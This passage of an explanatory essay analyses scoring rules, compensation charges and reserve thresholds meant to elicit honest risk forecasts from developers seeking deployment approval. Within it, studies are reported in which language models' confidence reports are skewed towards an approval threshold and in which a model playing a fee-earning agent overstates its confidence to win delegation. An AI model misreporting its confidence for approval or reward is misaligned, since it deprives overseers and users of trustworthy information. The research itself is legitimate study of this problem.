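The formula also shows why honest reporting is no longer the developer's best choice. The expected score peaks when the developer reports its true belief, and the curve is flat there, so reporting a slightly lower risk barely reduces the score. The chance of approval, however, rises steadily as the reported risk falls. In the Brier example, lowering the report from 3% to 2.5% costs $2.5 million in expected score but raises the chance of approval by five percentage points, which is worth $5 million.

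Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a smoothly varying payment to a strictly proper score keeps it strictly proper only if the payment is the same for every report. An approval rule that met this condition would not depend on what developers report. A hard threshold is slightly different because approval changes only at t. Developers whose risk estimates are far enough above t may still report them honestly, but those just above it do not. Lovén and Tarkoma credit the core of the theorem to Boutilier and other earlier work on scoring rules for decisions.

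Extra payments that do not depend on the report do not distort a proper score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a proper score for a language model's stated confidence with a reward for answering correctly. The model still does best by stating its true confidence, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whatever confidence it states. A payment that exactly cancelled the developer's stake in the decision would also restore the incentive to report honestly, which is the idea behind Boutilier's compensation rules.

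One kind of gradual approval lets the oversight body undo the distortion. If the chance of approval falls in a straight line as the reported risk rises, every developer under the Brier rule lowers its report by the same amount, half a percentage point in the example, and the body can add it back. The exception is developers who believe their risk is below 0.5%, who all report zero, so the body cannot tell them apart. But if the body actually approves at random along that line, it approves the developer who believes its risk is 3% three times out of four. The approval rule has to be steep at 1% to separate developers there, and that steepness causes the distortion.

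Secrecy avoids this trade-off for a while, since a secret threshold can be sharp. If it is 1%, the developer who reports 2.5% is still refused. But developers who apply repeatedly, or who see which of their competitors' reports pass, will gradually learn where the threshold is.

### What forecasters and language models do

Human forecasters change their reports when something other than the score is at stake. MacKay describes leading a football prediction tournament in his mathematics department with a few games to go. To protect his lead over the head of department, he reported more cautious probabilities than he believed. He also warns that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score, since a bonus for passing a certain score makes a proper rule improper.

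Competitions with a single prize usually push forecasts the other way, towards extremes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which the first forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

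Lovén and colleagues describe this conflict as a trilemma for AI agents. If some of an agent's most useful actions are less reliable than its overseer requires, the agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly, and act without asking permission. A developer can similarly accept a refusal, understate the risk, or submit a safer but less useful product that passes with an honest estimate.

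They tested what happens when a process selects for both accuracy and approval. They gave a small open-weight language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks with known answers and sampled up to 32 answers to each. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced. Asking it directly had not worked, because it gave its confidence as 100% in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest.

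For each task, a program then picked the answer with the highest payoff. The payoff was the Brier score, based on whether the answer was right, plus a bonus if the confidence (the probability of success) reached an approval threshold. The researchers varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed, which gave 540 configurations.

When the program chose among 32 answers for accuracy alone, the average Brier error fell from about 0.55 to 0.27. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the error was about 0.39, or 41% higher than without the bonus. That increase was 1.1 times its standard deviation across tasks. On tasks where the model was too unreliable to pass honestly, confidence bunched at the threshold, as the theory predicts: 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between the threshold of 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without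 selection. Confidence on these tasks also rose with the bonus until the bonus had the same weight as accuracy, then levelled off. All these effects disappeared when the program picked answers at random.

The paper's largest effect, 5.35 standard deviations, is much weaker evidence. It is the gap in overconfidence between tasks below the threshold and tasks above it. The gap was even larger, at 6.47, when the program picked at random, so it reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks.

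The researchers repeated the whole design with two other open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi. All five main tests came out the same way, and the bonus increased the error by 0.76 and 1.06 standard deviations. Confidence again rose with the size of the bonus, but this trend was statistically weaker than in the first model. The researchers disclose that two of the five tests differ from the versions they originally fixed in advance.

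A program selected the reports using a formula that rewarded passing the threshold, so some movement towards the threshold was almost guaranteed. The models themselves had no stake in approval and did not decide to exaggerate. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how far selection can shift the reports that real models produce. Its closest counterpart in a company is a team that runs many defensible analyses and submits one that passes, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. But the program also had access to the right answers, whereas a company has to choose its estimate before it knows whether harm will occur. The effect sizes are therefore weak evidence about companies, and Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training a model on the same rewards would produce the same pattern.

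In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They told the model its true chance of succeeding at each task and let it choose what confidence to report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. Where theory predicts that a perfectly calculating agent would always exaggerate, the model exaggerated less, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

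This agent received no score for accuracy, and only the risk to its reputation restrained it. The 56% therefore shows that a language model will exaggerate for a fee, but not how much a proper score would reduce the exaggeration. Arghal and colleagues also calculated that this behaviour destroyed 68% of the user's gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, which even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not recover.

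## Paying back the approval stake

A developer understates its risk when approval is worth more to it than the score it loses by doing so. Making the score large enough to outweigh approval takes billions of dollars, so Boutilier proposes cancelling the value of approval instead. Under what he calls a compensation rule, the oversight body pays the developer an ordinary proper score minus whatever the developer gains from the decision its report triggers.

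In the running example, approval is worth $100 million and refusal is worth nothing, so the body charges $100 million for approval. Here is what the developer who believes the risk is 3% can then expect under the Brier rule, with K at only $1 million:

| Report | Decision | Value of approval | Charge | Expected score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Approve | $100,000,000 | −$100,000,000 | −$29,500 | −$29,500 |
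| 3% | Refuse | $0 | $0 | −$29,100 | −$29,100 |

The developer loses $400 by understating the risk and gains nothing in return. With the charge, any K above zero is enough to keep this developer honest, whereas K had to be $250 billion without it. The body could instead charge nothing for approval and pay the developer $100 million on refusal, since the developer would then have $100 million either way.

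Boutilier assumes that the body can score the forecast whatever it decides. After a refusal it usually can't, which is a separate problem.

### Why every honest rule has this form

Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honest reporting optimal for an expert with a stake in the decision if, and only if, the payment is a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision. The developer picks the report that maximises its payment plus its gain. This total depends only on the report and the outcome, so it is itself a scoring rule, and honest reporting is optimal exactly when that rule is proper.

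Under Lovén and Tarkoma's restatement of the theorem for approvals, the body must use a proper score and also charge an approved developer exactly the value of its stake. The payment on refusal also meets this condition, because adding a fixed $100 million to a proper score leaves it proper.

The developer's gain from approval can also depend on the outcome. If harm would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business, approval brings it $100 million when there is no harm and a loss of $1.9 billion when there is. Cancelling this stake in full would mean charging $100 million for approval and then paying the developer $2 billion if harm occurred, which would remove the developer's own reason to prevent harm. The body can avoid this by choosing a proper score that already includes a large penalty for harm, as rules that make the developer pay for harm do.

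### Who would take part

Honest developers may not want to join a scheme that charges them $100 million. Boutilier defines a weak and a strong standard for participation. A rule meets the weak standard if an honest expert never expects to pay the decision maker. It meets the strong standard if the payment and the decision together always leave an honest expert at least as well off as simply getting the decision it preferred.

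The payment on refusal meets both standards, while the charge on approval meets neither. Boutilier shows that the cheapest way to meet the strong standard is to pay experts exactly what they lose when the decision isn't the one they prefer. Here that means paying the developer $100 million on refusal and nothing on approval. The developer then does equally well whatever it reports, so the body has to add a small proper score to give the developer a reason to be honest.

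The weak standard saves less money than it seems to, because an honest developer's total can't drop suddenly at the threshold. If developers who believe the risk is 1% ended up $100 million better off than those who believe it is 1.01%, the second group would report 1%. So if approved developers keep the full value of approval, the body has to pay nearly $100 million to those it narrowly refuses. It can pay less to developers who believe the risk is much higher, but only if it can score their forecasts after refusing them.

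Which standard matters depends on what happens to a developer that reports nothing. If the law forbids release without approval, a developer that stays out earns nothing, so it will accept a charge as large as the stake. (At a K of $1 million, a fixed fee of $250,000 would cover the highest expected Brier penalty.) But a charge as large as the stake takes the full value of approval, leaving little reason to develop the product. If developers may release without permission, as AI companies mostly can, they will stay out of any scheme that leaves them worse off than releasing without it.

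Paying developers on refusal creates the opposite problem, because it attracts worthless applications. Anyone could submit a dangerous prototype with no commercial value, truthfully report a 90% risk, and collect $100 million when the body refused it. A hundred such applicants would cost $10 billion. A scoring rule can't screen them out because their reports are honest. A $100 million application fee would deter them, but the payment on refusal would cancel the fee for refused developers, so the scheme would amount to charging $100 million for approval.

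Boutilier recommends compensation mainly when the expert's interests are close to the decision maker's, the expert's stake is small, or the decision maker can require a forecast. A company can require forecasts from its own engineers and can spot an invented project more easily than a regulator can. The subsidy generally grows in proportion to the number of interested experts asked in turn, so asking several doesn't spread the cost.

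### When the body does not know the stake

The charge has to match the stake, and the developer knows its stake better than anyone. The body can't rely on asking, because a developer that must pay whatever it says approval is worth will name a small figure. Inside a company, much of the stake may not be money. A team leader may want the release to get a promotion or a bigger team, and Lovén and Tarkoma point out that a payment scheme may be unable to offset such a stake.

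Boutilier replies that decision makers usually know roughly what the expert stands to gain. He argues that it would be odd, for example, if a chief strategy officer had no rough idea of what a division head would gain from a new project. He therefore assumes that the decision maker knows each of the expert's gains to within δ and sets the compensation somewhere inside that range. The expert can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The factor of two covers the case where the decision maker overestimates one decision's value to the expert and underestimates another's. If the decision maker uses the same point in every range, such as the lower limit, the expert can gain at most δ.

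Suppose the body knows that approval is worth between $95 million and $105 million, so δ is $10 million, and charges $95 million. A developer whose stake is really $105 million still gains $10 million from approval. Its decision to understate follows the same formula as before, with δ in place of B. Under the Brier rule it reports t whenever

δ > K(p − t)²

so the largest understatement is √(δ/K). With K at $10 billion, this is √0.001, or about 3.2 percentage points, which is three times the threshold itself. The table shows the highest belief at which a developer still gains by reporting 1%:

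| K = $10 billion | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 11% | 2.7% |
| Charge up to $10 million too low | 4.2% | 1.5% |

Because of the square root, knowing the stake to within 10% removes only about two thirds of the error under the Brier rule. To reduce the error to half a percentage point at this K, the body would have to know a $100 million stake to within $250,000.

The logarithmic rule again does better because its curve bends more sharply near the threshold, which Boutilier shows is the only place where a sharp bend is needed. The difference matters because wrongly approving a developer who believes the risk is 4.2% loses the public about 3.2 times the benefit of a trouble-free deployment, while approving one who believes it is 1.5% loses about half that benefit.

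Charging too much can lead developers to overstate their risk. A developer that has to pay $105 million for an approval worth $95 million would rather be refused. Under the Brier rule with K at $10 billion, even a developer certain that its product is safe loses only $1 million by reporting a risk slightly above 1%, so an overcharge of more than $1 million would lead every safe developer to overstate its risk. Under the logarithmic rule, an overcharge of $10 million would have this effect only on developers that believe the risk is above about 0.6%. The body should probably charge its lowest plausible estimate of the approval's value and accept that some developers will understate their risk.

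A better payment rule won't remove the remaining error. In *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) studies rules under which an expert reports only a probability. He proves that if two different stakes are possible at every belief, however close together the stakes are, no such rule can make honesty optimal for everyone and also let the decision depend on the report. When approval depends on a sharp threshold, a developer whose belief is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between approval and refusal, or developers with beliefs just to one side of it will misreport. But a charge that makes a developer with a $95 million stake indifferent leaves one with a $105 million stake wanting approval. The proof also covers rules that approve at random.

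The body can do better by asking developers for their stake as well as the probability, and making payments depend on both answers. Cowgill works out which decision rules this allows, and a single threshold of 1% for everybody is still not one of them. At some levels of risk, the body has to approve developers who have more to gain and refuse those who have less, which a regulator might find hard to defend. For some decision rules, the body also has to pay developers extra to keep them honest about both numbers. Cowgill's main example needs no extra payment, and the scheme reduces to a charge when an approved project turns out badly, which is close to making the developer pay for harm.

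### Hiding the threshold or approving at random

Compensation works even if the developer doesn't know the threshold. Boutilier notes that the decision maker can announce the score and promise to subtract whatever its decision is worth to the expert. The expert only needs to be able to check afterwards which decision it made. If the deduction is exact, knowing the threshold doesn't help the developer, so secrecy helps only when the deduction is wrong or missing.

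Suppose the developer who believes the risk is 3% still gains $10 million from approval after the charge, K is $10 billion under the Brier rule, and the body's threshold is 1%. If the developer knows the threshold, it reports 1% and the body approves it. If it instead thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, it reports 2.5% and the body refuses it. With the same uncertainty about the threshold, it would also report 2.5% if there were no charge and K were $100 billion.

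Random approval has a similar effect, but it leads the body to make some bad decisions. Boutilier's example is a "soft max" policy, under which the body is more likely to take a decision the better it looks for the public, but is never certain to take it. One version sets the odds of approval at e to the power of 1 − r/t, where r is the reported risk and t is the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the body would approve a developer that honestly reported 0.2% only 69% of the time, and would still approve one that honestly reported 3% 12% of the time. The developer who believes 3% and has $10 million left to gain would report about 2%, which raises its chance of approval to 26%.

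A more curved score shrinks the distortion without removing it, and Cowgill's theorem rules out complete honesty whenever the stake is uncertain. Boutilier therefore seems too optimistic when he suggests, in a closing remark to the 2011 version of his paper, that random approval could restore complete honesty if the score were curved enough.

### Developers who dislike risk

Even a perfectly chosen charge only cancels the developer's interest in approval. A risk-averse developer can still shift its report towards 50%, which overstates the risk of a rare harm. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that this happens under the standard scoring rules, and that the shift grows with the forecaster's risk aversion.

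They also give an exact formula for the logarithmic rule when the forecaster's dislike of risk doesn't change with its wealth. If α measures that dislike, the report r satisfies

(1 − r)/r = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + αK))

A larger K makes the exponent smaller and pulls the report closer to 50%. Suppose the developer would only just accept a coin toss in which it wins $1 billion or loses $490 million, so that α is 1 per billion dollars. If it thought only about its score, it would report:

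| Score scale K | Report at a belief of 0.2% | Report at a belief of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.21% | 3.1% |
| $100 million | 0.35% | 4.1% |
| $760 million | 2.8% | 12% |
| $7.6 billion | 33% | 40% |

The last two rows show the scales that would stop a risk-neutral developer who believes its risk is 3% from reporting 1%, first when the charge is $10 million too low and then when there is no charge. At either scale, a cautious developer with a very safe product would report a risk above the threshold. This is a strong argument for compensation, because a body that knows the stake well can use a small score, which distorts cautious developers' reports very little. The argument weakens as the stake becomes more uncertain, because the body then needs a large score. The effect of scale also depends on the kind of caution. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller find that changing the scale,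 K, does not affect the report of a forecaster with constant relative risk aversion and no wealth other than the score.

If the body knows how much the developer dislikes risk, it can correct the payments. It calculates an ordinary proper score and pays the amount of money whose utility to the developer equals that score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show that for forecasters with the same constant dislike of risk as in the table, every rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. They also ask which rule gives the forecaster the strongest reason to do costly research when payments must stay within fixed limits. One best rule depends only on whether the report is above or below the probability both sides started with. It rewards a developer for finding out that its product is safer or more dangerous than expected, but gives the developer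 no positive reason to say by how much.

More often, the body won't know how cautious the developer is. Liu and Saona prove that a rule that works for every degree of caution can reveal at most which of the two outcomes the forecaster thinks is more likely. Apart from special treatment of reports of 0% and 100%, such a rule pays one fixed amount if the outcome named as more likely happens and a smaller one if it doesn't. This makes it useless for rare harms, because developers who believe the risk is 0.2%, 3% or 40% would all answer that harm is less likely than not.

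That result applies to fixed sums of money. The classical way to avoid this limit is to pay in lottery tickets, an idea that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace to Cedric Smith in 1961 and to Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf in 1979. The body fixes one prize and uses the score to set the developer's chance of winning it. A developer can only win or lose, so however cautious it is, it wants the highest chance of winning. Under the Brier rule, that chance could be 1 − (r − y)², where y is again 1 if harm occurs and 0 if not. The developer then maximises its expected chance of winning by reporting its belief.

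The experimental evidence on lottery tickets is mixed, according to Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, so people may not treat chances of winning as the theory assumes. The method also needs a score with a lower limit, because a chance of winning can't be negative. To use the logarithmic rule, which is better suited to rare harms, the body would have to forbid reports very close to zero.

Lottery tickets also don't strengthen a weak incentive. Under the Brier version, a developer that believes the risk is 3% has a 97.09% chance of winning if it reports 3% and a 97.05% chance if it reports 1%. With a $1 billion prize, honesty adds $400,000 to its expected winnings. That is far less than the $10 million it could gain by underreporting if the body had underestimated its approval stake by that much.

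## Setting the approval bar to allow for exaggeration

An oversight body that can't cancel a developer's stake in approval can require a lower reported risk than the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose the body wants to approve every developer that believes the risk is 1% or less. It announces that it will approve only reports of 0.16% or less, and expects those developers to understate their risk as needed to qualify. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, with the right bar, the body approves exactly the developers it would have approved if it had known their beliefs.

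A stricter bar achieves nothing if developers can report any number without penalty. Under a proper score, a developer that reports 0.16% faces a larger expected penalty if it believes the risk is 3% than if it believes the risk is 0.5%. The body can therefore choose a bar that is worth meeting for a developer that believes 0.5%, but not for one that believes 3%.

### The reserve report

The right bar depends on the borderline developer, whose belief is exactly t. Reporting t costs this developer nothing in expected score, and the cost grows as it reports less. The reserve report, r₀, is the report at which that cost equals the value of approval:

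K × D(t, r₀) = B

Here K × D(p, r) is the amount a developer loses by reporting r when its belief is p. Under the Brier rule, this loss is K(p − r)².

The body then approves every report at or below r₀. The proof that this sorts developers correctly takes three steps:

1. A developer whose belief is above r₀ has only two reports worth considering. It can report honestly and accept refusal, or it can report r₀, the cheapest report that passes.
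2. The cost of reporting r₀ rises with the developer's belief. In the picture of the bowl-shaped curve, this cost is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the line that touches it at r₀. The gap widens as p moves away from r₀.
3. The gap equals B when p = t, because that is how the body chose r₀. The lie therefore costs more than B for every developer above t, and less than B for every developer between r₀ and t.

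Developers whose risk estimate is above t report it honestly, and the body refuses them. Those with estimates between r₀ and t report r₀ and pass, while those below r₀ report honestly and pass. A developer whose estimate is exactly t is indifferent between reporting t and reporting r₀. The argument holds for every strictly proper score, as long as a reserve report exists.

In the running example, approval is worth $100 million and the threshold is 1%. With a logarithmic score and K at $10 billion, the reserve report is about 0.16%:

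| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.16% | Actual report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Not needed | 0.1% | Approve |
| 0.2% | $0.5 million | 0.16% | Approve |
| 0.5% | $23 million | 0.16% | Approve |
| 0.9% | $82 million | 0.16% | Approve |
| 1.1% | $119 million | 1.1% | Refuse |
| 3% | $601 million | 3% | Refuse |

If the score stayed the same and the bar were 1%, developers who believe their risk is as high as 2.7% would pass, and the one at 1.1% would only have to lower its report by a tenth of a percentage point. With the bar at 0.16%, that developer has to report about a seventh of what it believes, and it would lose more on the score than the approval is worth.

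### How large the score has to be

Under the Brier rule, the reserve report is t − √(B/K). It can't be negative, so it exists only if K is at least B/t², or $1 trillion in the example. At that minimum, the bar is zero, and every developer whose risk is below 1% has to claim that its product is perfectly safe to be approved. Under the logarithmic rule, a reserve report always exists, because the cost of misreporting grows without limit as the report approaches zero.

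| Score scale K | Logarithmic reserve | Brier reserve |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.000017% | None |
| $10 billion | 0.16% | None |
| $100 billion | 0.62% | None |
| $1 trillion | 0.87% | 0% |

The figure in the top row is one in six million. The theory still holds there, but it assumes that a company will stake billions of dollars on the difference between one in six million and one in a million.

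A small K also doesn't avoid large penalties. If the borderline developer reports r₀ instead of t, it pays more if harm occurs and slightly less if it doesn't. For its expected loss to equal B, the extra penalty after harm must be at least B/t, or $10 billion, under any proper score. In the logarithmic example with K at $10 billion, the extra penalty is about $18 billion. If developers can't pay that much, some whose risk is above the threshold will pass the bar.

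When K is too small for a Brier reserve, no fixed bar sorts developers correctly. With K at $250 billion, even a bar at zero lets in every developer whose risk is 2% or less. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the body can still exclude the risky developers by approving a report of zero only some of the time. The right chance of approval is Kt²/B, or 25% here. Reporting zero is then worth $25 million on average to a developer at the threshold, which is exactly what the lie costs it. This is the best the body can do if it refuses to approve anyone above the threshold, but it turns away three quarters of the safe developers.

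### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists had already found that a tester may want to set a stricter standard than the one it cares about. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study applicants who can secretly falsify what a test measures, at a cost. In the best test, applicants who meet the real standard falsify to reach a higher one. The test also gives unqualified applicants some chance of approval, to discourage them from falsifying. A body with a reserve report doesn't need to give them that chance.

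Computer scientists have studied the same problem in classifiers, such as those that decide who gets a loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that when people can change the features an institution looks at, the institution's best threshold is at least as high as it would be without gaming. Part of the burden falls on people who deserved to pass anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls their extra effort the "cost of strategy".

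In the approval example, a developer that believes the risk is 0.5% gives up $23 million in expected score to pass. It would still prefer the reserve rule to a $100 million charge for approval. The $23 million also goes to the oversight body, whereas effort spent gaming a classifier may benefit nobody.

### Why the best rule makes reports false

The reserve rule leads every developer whose true risk estimate is between 0.16% and 1% to report the same false number. A cleverer approval rule can't avoid this, because unless the approving body charges for approval, it can get honest reports from every developer only if the reports don't affect its decision.

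To see why, suppose that every developer reports honestly under the Brier rule, with K at $1 trillion. Understating the risk by a tenth of a percentage point costs a developer $1 million. Raising its chance of approval by one percentage point is also worth $1 million, so the developer would lie if the lower report raised that chance by any more. Going from a report of 1% to a report of zero takes ten such steps, so the chances of approval at those two reports differ by at most ten percentage points.

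The same argument works with smaller steps. Understating by a hundredth of a percentage point costs only $10,000, so each step can change the chance of approval by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. A hundred of these steps lead from 1% to zero, so the total difference can be at most one percentage point. Smaller steps bring this limit toward zero, so the chance of approval has to be the same whether the developer reports 1% or zero.

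Lovén and Tarkoma also show that any rule that sorts correctly must never approve a report between the threshold and certain harm, and can't guarantee approval to any report above the reserve. Developers whose risk is between the reserve and the threshold therefore have to understate it to be sure of approval. The "endogeneity" in the paper's title refers to the body creating these false reports itself by choosing the rule that gives it the best decisions.

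### Why the bar does not depend on how risky developers are

Without a score, the body's decision depended on what it believed about developers in general. The reserve report depends only on the threshold, the approval stake and the score, so the same bar works whether nearly all developers are safe or nearly all are dangerous.

The term "reserve report" comes from the reserve price in an auction, below which the seller won't sell. In Roger Myerson's classic theory of auctions, the best reserve price depends on the population of buyers, because a higher price earns more from some buyers but loses others. An oversight body with the right reserve report faces no such trade-off, since it loses no safe developers and approves no dangerous ones. It only needs to know the point at which the borderline developer would stop finding the lie worthwhile.

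### How gradual the rule can be

A real committee probably can't treat 0.159% and 0.161% as completely different cases, so its chance of approving a product will tend to fall gradually as the reported risk rises. A gradual rule can sort just as well as a sharp bar, as long as the borderline developer never gains by reporting a risk above the reserve.

If a report of 0.5% would cost the borderline developer $19 million, the body can give that report at most a 19% chance of approval. For a report of 0.25%, the limit is 64%. A rule that stays within these limits and approves every report at or below the reserve leads to the same decisions as the sharp bar.

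If the chance of approval falls in a straight line, Lovén and Tarkoma give the least steep line that works. For the usual scores, its slope is

K × G″(r₀) × (t − r₀) / B

where G″ is the curvature of the score at the reserve, with K set to 1. In the logarithmic example, the chance of approval has to fall by about 5.3 percentage points for each hundredth of a percentage point of reported risk. Approval is then certain at 0.16% and impossible from about 0.35%. A Brier score with the same reserve would need a line less than half as steep, but K would have to be $1.4 trillion.

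A line that falls from certain approval at 0.16% to certain refusal at 1%, the true threshold, is far too shallow. A developer that believes the risk is 1.4% could report about 0.64% and have a 43% chance of approval, although the body wants to refuse it.

Small errors in the slope do little harm. Just below the required slope, the public's loss is roughly proportional to the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth. This is because half as many developers get the wrong treatment, each one's chance of approval changes by half as much, and those developers are on average half as far from the threshold, and mistakes matter less closer to it.

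### When the body misjudges the stake

The reserve report is only as good as the body's estimate of B. Suppose the body believes that approval is worth $100 million and sets the bar at 0.16%, again with the logarithmic score and K at $10 billion. The highest belief that passes depends on what approval is really worth:

| True stake | Highest belief that passes |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.70% |
| $80 million | 0.89% |
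| $100 million | 1.0% |
| $120 million | 1.1% |
| $200 million | 1.5% |
| $1 billion | 4.3% |

If the body overestimates the stake, it refuses safe developers, and if it underestimates the stake, it approves dangerous ones. Even so, underestimating the stake by half works better than ignoring it and setting the bar at 1%.

Small errors in estimating the stake also do less harm under the reserve rule than under a charge for approval. If the body underestimates the stake by $10 million, the reserve rule lets in developers who believe their risk is as high as about 1.05%. With the same score, a charge that is $10 million too low lets in developers who believe it is as high as 1.5%, because the bar stays at 1% and small lies carry only a small penalty. Under the reserve rule the lie is already large, so the expected penalty rises quickly with the risk the developer believes in. The charge still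 has the big advantage that a body that knows the stake exactly can use a tiny score.

The bar is harder to set when developers have different stakes. With a bar of 0.16% for everyone, a small company with $50 million to gain passes only if it believes the risk is below 0.70%, while a large company with $200 million to gain passes even if it believes the risk is as high as 1.5%. The body would then refuse the small company's product at a risk of 0.8% and approve the large company's at 1.4%.

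Lovén and colleagues note that there may be no single bar that sorts developers correctly when their stakes differ. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) describes the same problem with two groups of people, one of which can game a classifier more easily. A threshold that sorts one group perfectly wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects some people in the other. The oversight body could set separate bars, at about 0.30% for the small company and 0.05% for the large one. But each company would then want to look as if it had little to gain, and the body would have to explain why the limits differ when the acceptable risk is the same.

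For AI agents that ask permission to act, the ratio of B to K depends on how strongly training rewarded getting permission relative to forecasting accurately. A company that trains its own agent can lower that ratio, which moves the reserve closer to the true threshold and reduces the exaggeration, but an outside overseer may not know the ratio.

### What else the result assumes

The body also has to keep to its rule. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know how the bar works honestly reports 0.5%. The body has good reason to think the product is safe enough, because under the rule no developer who believes the risk is above 1% has any reason to report 0.5%. But if it approves the product, other developers learn that 0.5% passes. With K at $10 billion, every developer who believes the risk is about 1.8% or less would then report 0.5%.

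Lovén and Tarkoma therefore assume that the body announces its rule first and sticks to it. Related work suggests what may happen if it doesn't. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who keeps testing a worker on probation and can't commit to future decisions. The employer either decides correctly after a wasteful delay, or decides at once and risks a mistake. In *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021), a customer responds less to a platform's forecasts when the platform can distort them with little penalty.

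Keeping to the rule is unfair to developers who report honestly. The body refuses an engineer who believes the risk is 0.5% and says so, but approves a competitor who believes it is 0.9% and reports 0.16%. The body could reduce this unfairness by announcing that developers should report 0.16% for any belief up to 1%. The report would then work more like an agreed code than a lie.

The theory assumes that developers take part. With the logarithmic score and K at $10 billion, a developer that believes the risk is 0.5% and reports 0.16% expects to lose about $338 million in score to gain an approval worth $100 million. If developers could stay out at no cost and the body paid them no fixed fee, only those that believe their risk is below about 0.13% would apply. Paying each applicant a fee of $560 million would bring in every developer that believes its risk is 1% or less, but it would also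 attract companies with safe, worthless products.

The theory also assumes that the body scores every report, but a refused deployment normally has no outcome to score. It covers only one harm, whereas a developer reporting on several, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, can choose which probability to understate. The body then has to decide which combinations of probabilities to accept, and whether it can approve the right deployments depends on the scoring rule.

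### What the published number tells other people

The body can make the right decision from a report of 0.16% because it knows that the developer's belief lies between 0.16% and 1%. Other readers may take the number literally. If the beliefs of developers who report 0.16% are spread evenly over that range, their average is 0.58%, more than three times the published figure. A reader who took the reports literally would expect between one and two harmful deployments in every thousand, while the developers would expect about six.

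Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish uses where only the approval matters from uses where the number matters too. An insurer that based its premium on 0.16% would lose money, and a second regulator with a threshold of 0.5% would approve products it should refuse. Averaging many developers' reports doesn't help, because the reports all err in the same direction. The reserve rule is also a bad fit for bank regulation, because capital requirements depend on the number itself.

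No formula can correct the reported risk, because developers with many different beliefs all report the same number. Many reports of exactly 0.16% would show that developers are exaggerating their safety, but not how much any one of them is exaggerating. If other people need the probability itself, the body has to charge for approval instead. It would then get honest reports, but its decisions would be no better than with a correctly set reserve. A body that only needs to decide whether to approve could keep the reserve rule and publish "at most 1%" instead of 0.16%.

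## Scoring forecasts when refused deployments are never observed

Compensation and the reserve rule both assume that the oversight body can score a forecast even after a refusal, when there is normally no outcome to score it against. The missing outcomes distort incentives even for an expert who doesn't care whether the body approves the system.

### How an expert without a stake can gain by lying

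Suppose the body hires an outside assessor with no stake in whether systems are approved. The body uses the Brier rule with K at $1 million, approves systems with a reported risk of 1% or less, and can score only the forecasts for systems it approves. An assessor who believes the risk is 0.5% expects a penalty of $4,975 for reporting that figure. If the assessor reports 2% instead, the body refuses the system and the assessor pays nothing. The assessor therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting a risk above 1% for every system, whatever it believes.

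Paying the assessor a fee for each scored forecast can reverse the problem. A fee of $250,000 makes approvals profitable, so the assessor would report 1% for any system whose risk it estimates at between 1% and about 25%.

The right fee is $9,900, the penalty an honest assessor expects when it believes the risk is exactly 1%. An assessor that believes the risk is 0.5% then expects to earn $4,925 by reporting that figure. One that believes the risk is 3% would expect to lose $19,600 by reporting 1%, so it prefers a report that leads to refusal. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, apply the same idea to small loans, where a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They prove that an adviser paid this way has a strict incentive to be honest about borrowers who qualify, but only a weak one about the rest.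 Similarly, in the approval example, an assessor that believes the risk is 3% earns nothing whether it reports 3% or 40%, because both reports lead to refusal.

A body that only has to approve or refuse a system can accept that. It needs more if it wants to know how dangerous a refused system is, perhaps to decide which safeguards would make it acceptable, or if it is choosing among several options, as in the example Chen and colleagues work through.

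A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. Experts revise a public forecast in turn, and each is paid for how much its revision improves on the previous one. The company scores only the forecast for the investment it makes. The last expert finds these numbers:

| | Current forecast of profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

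If the expert reports honestly, the solar forecast falls to 1/3 and the company chooses wind. The expert has not changed the wind forecast, so it earns nothing. But if the expert corrects the solar forecast and also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert gets paid for its correction.

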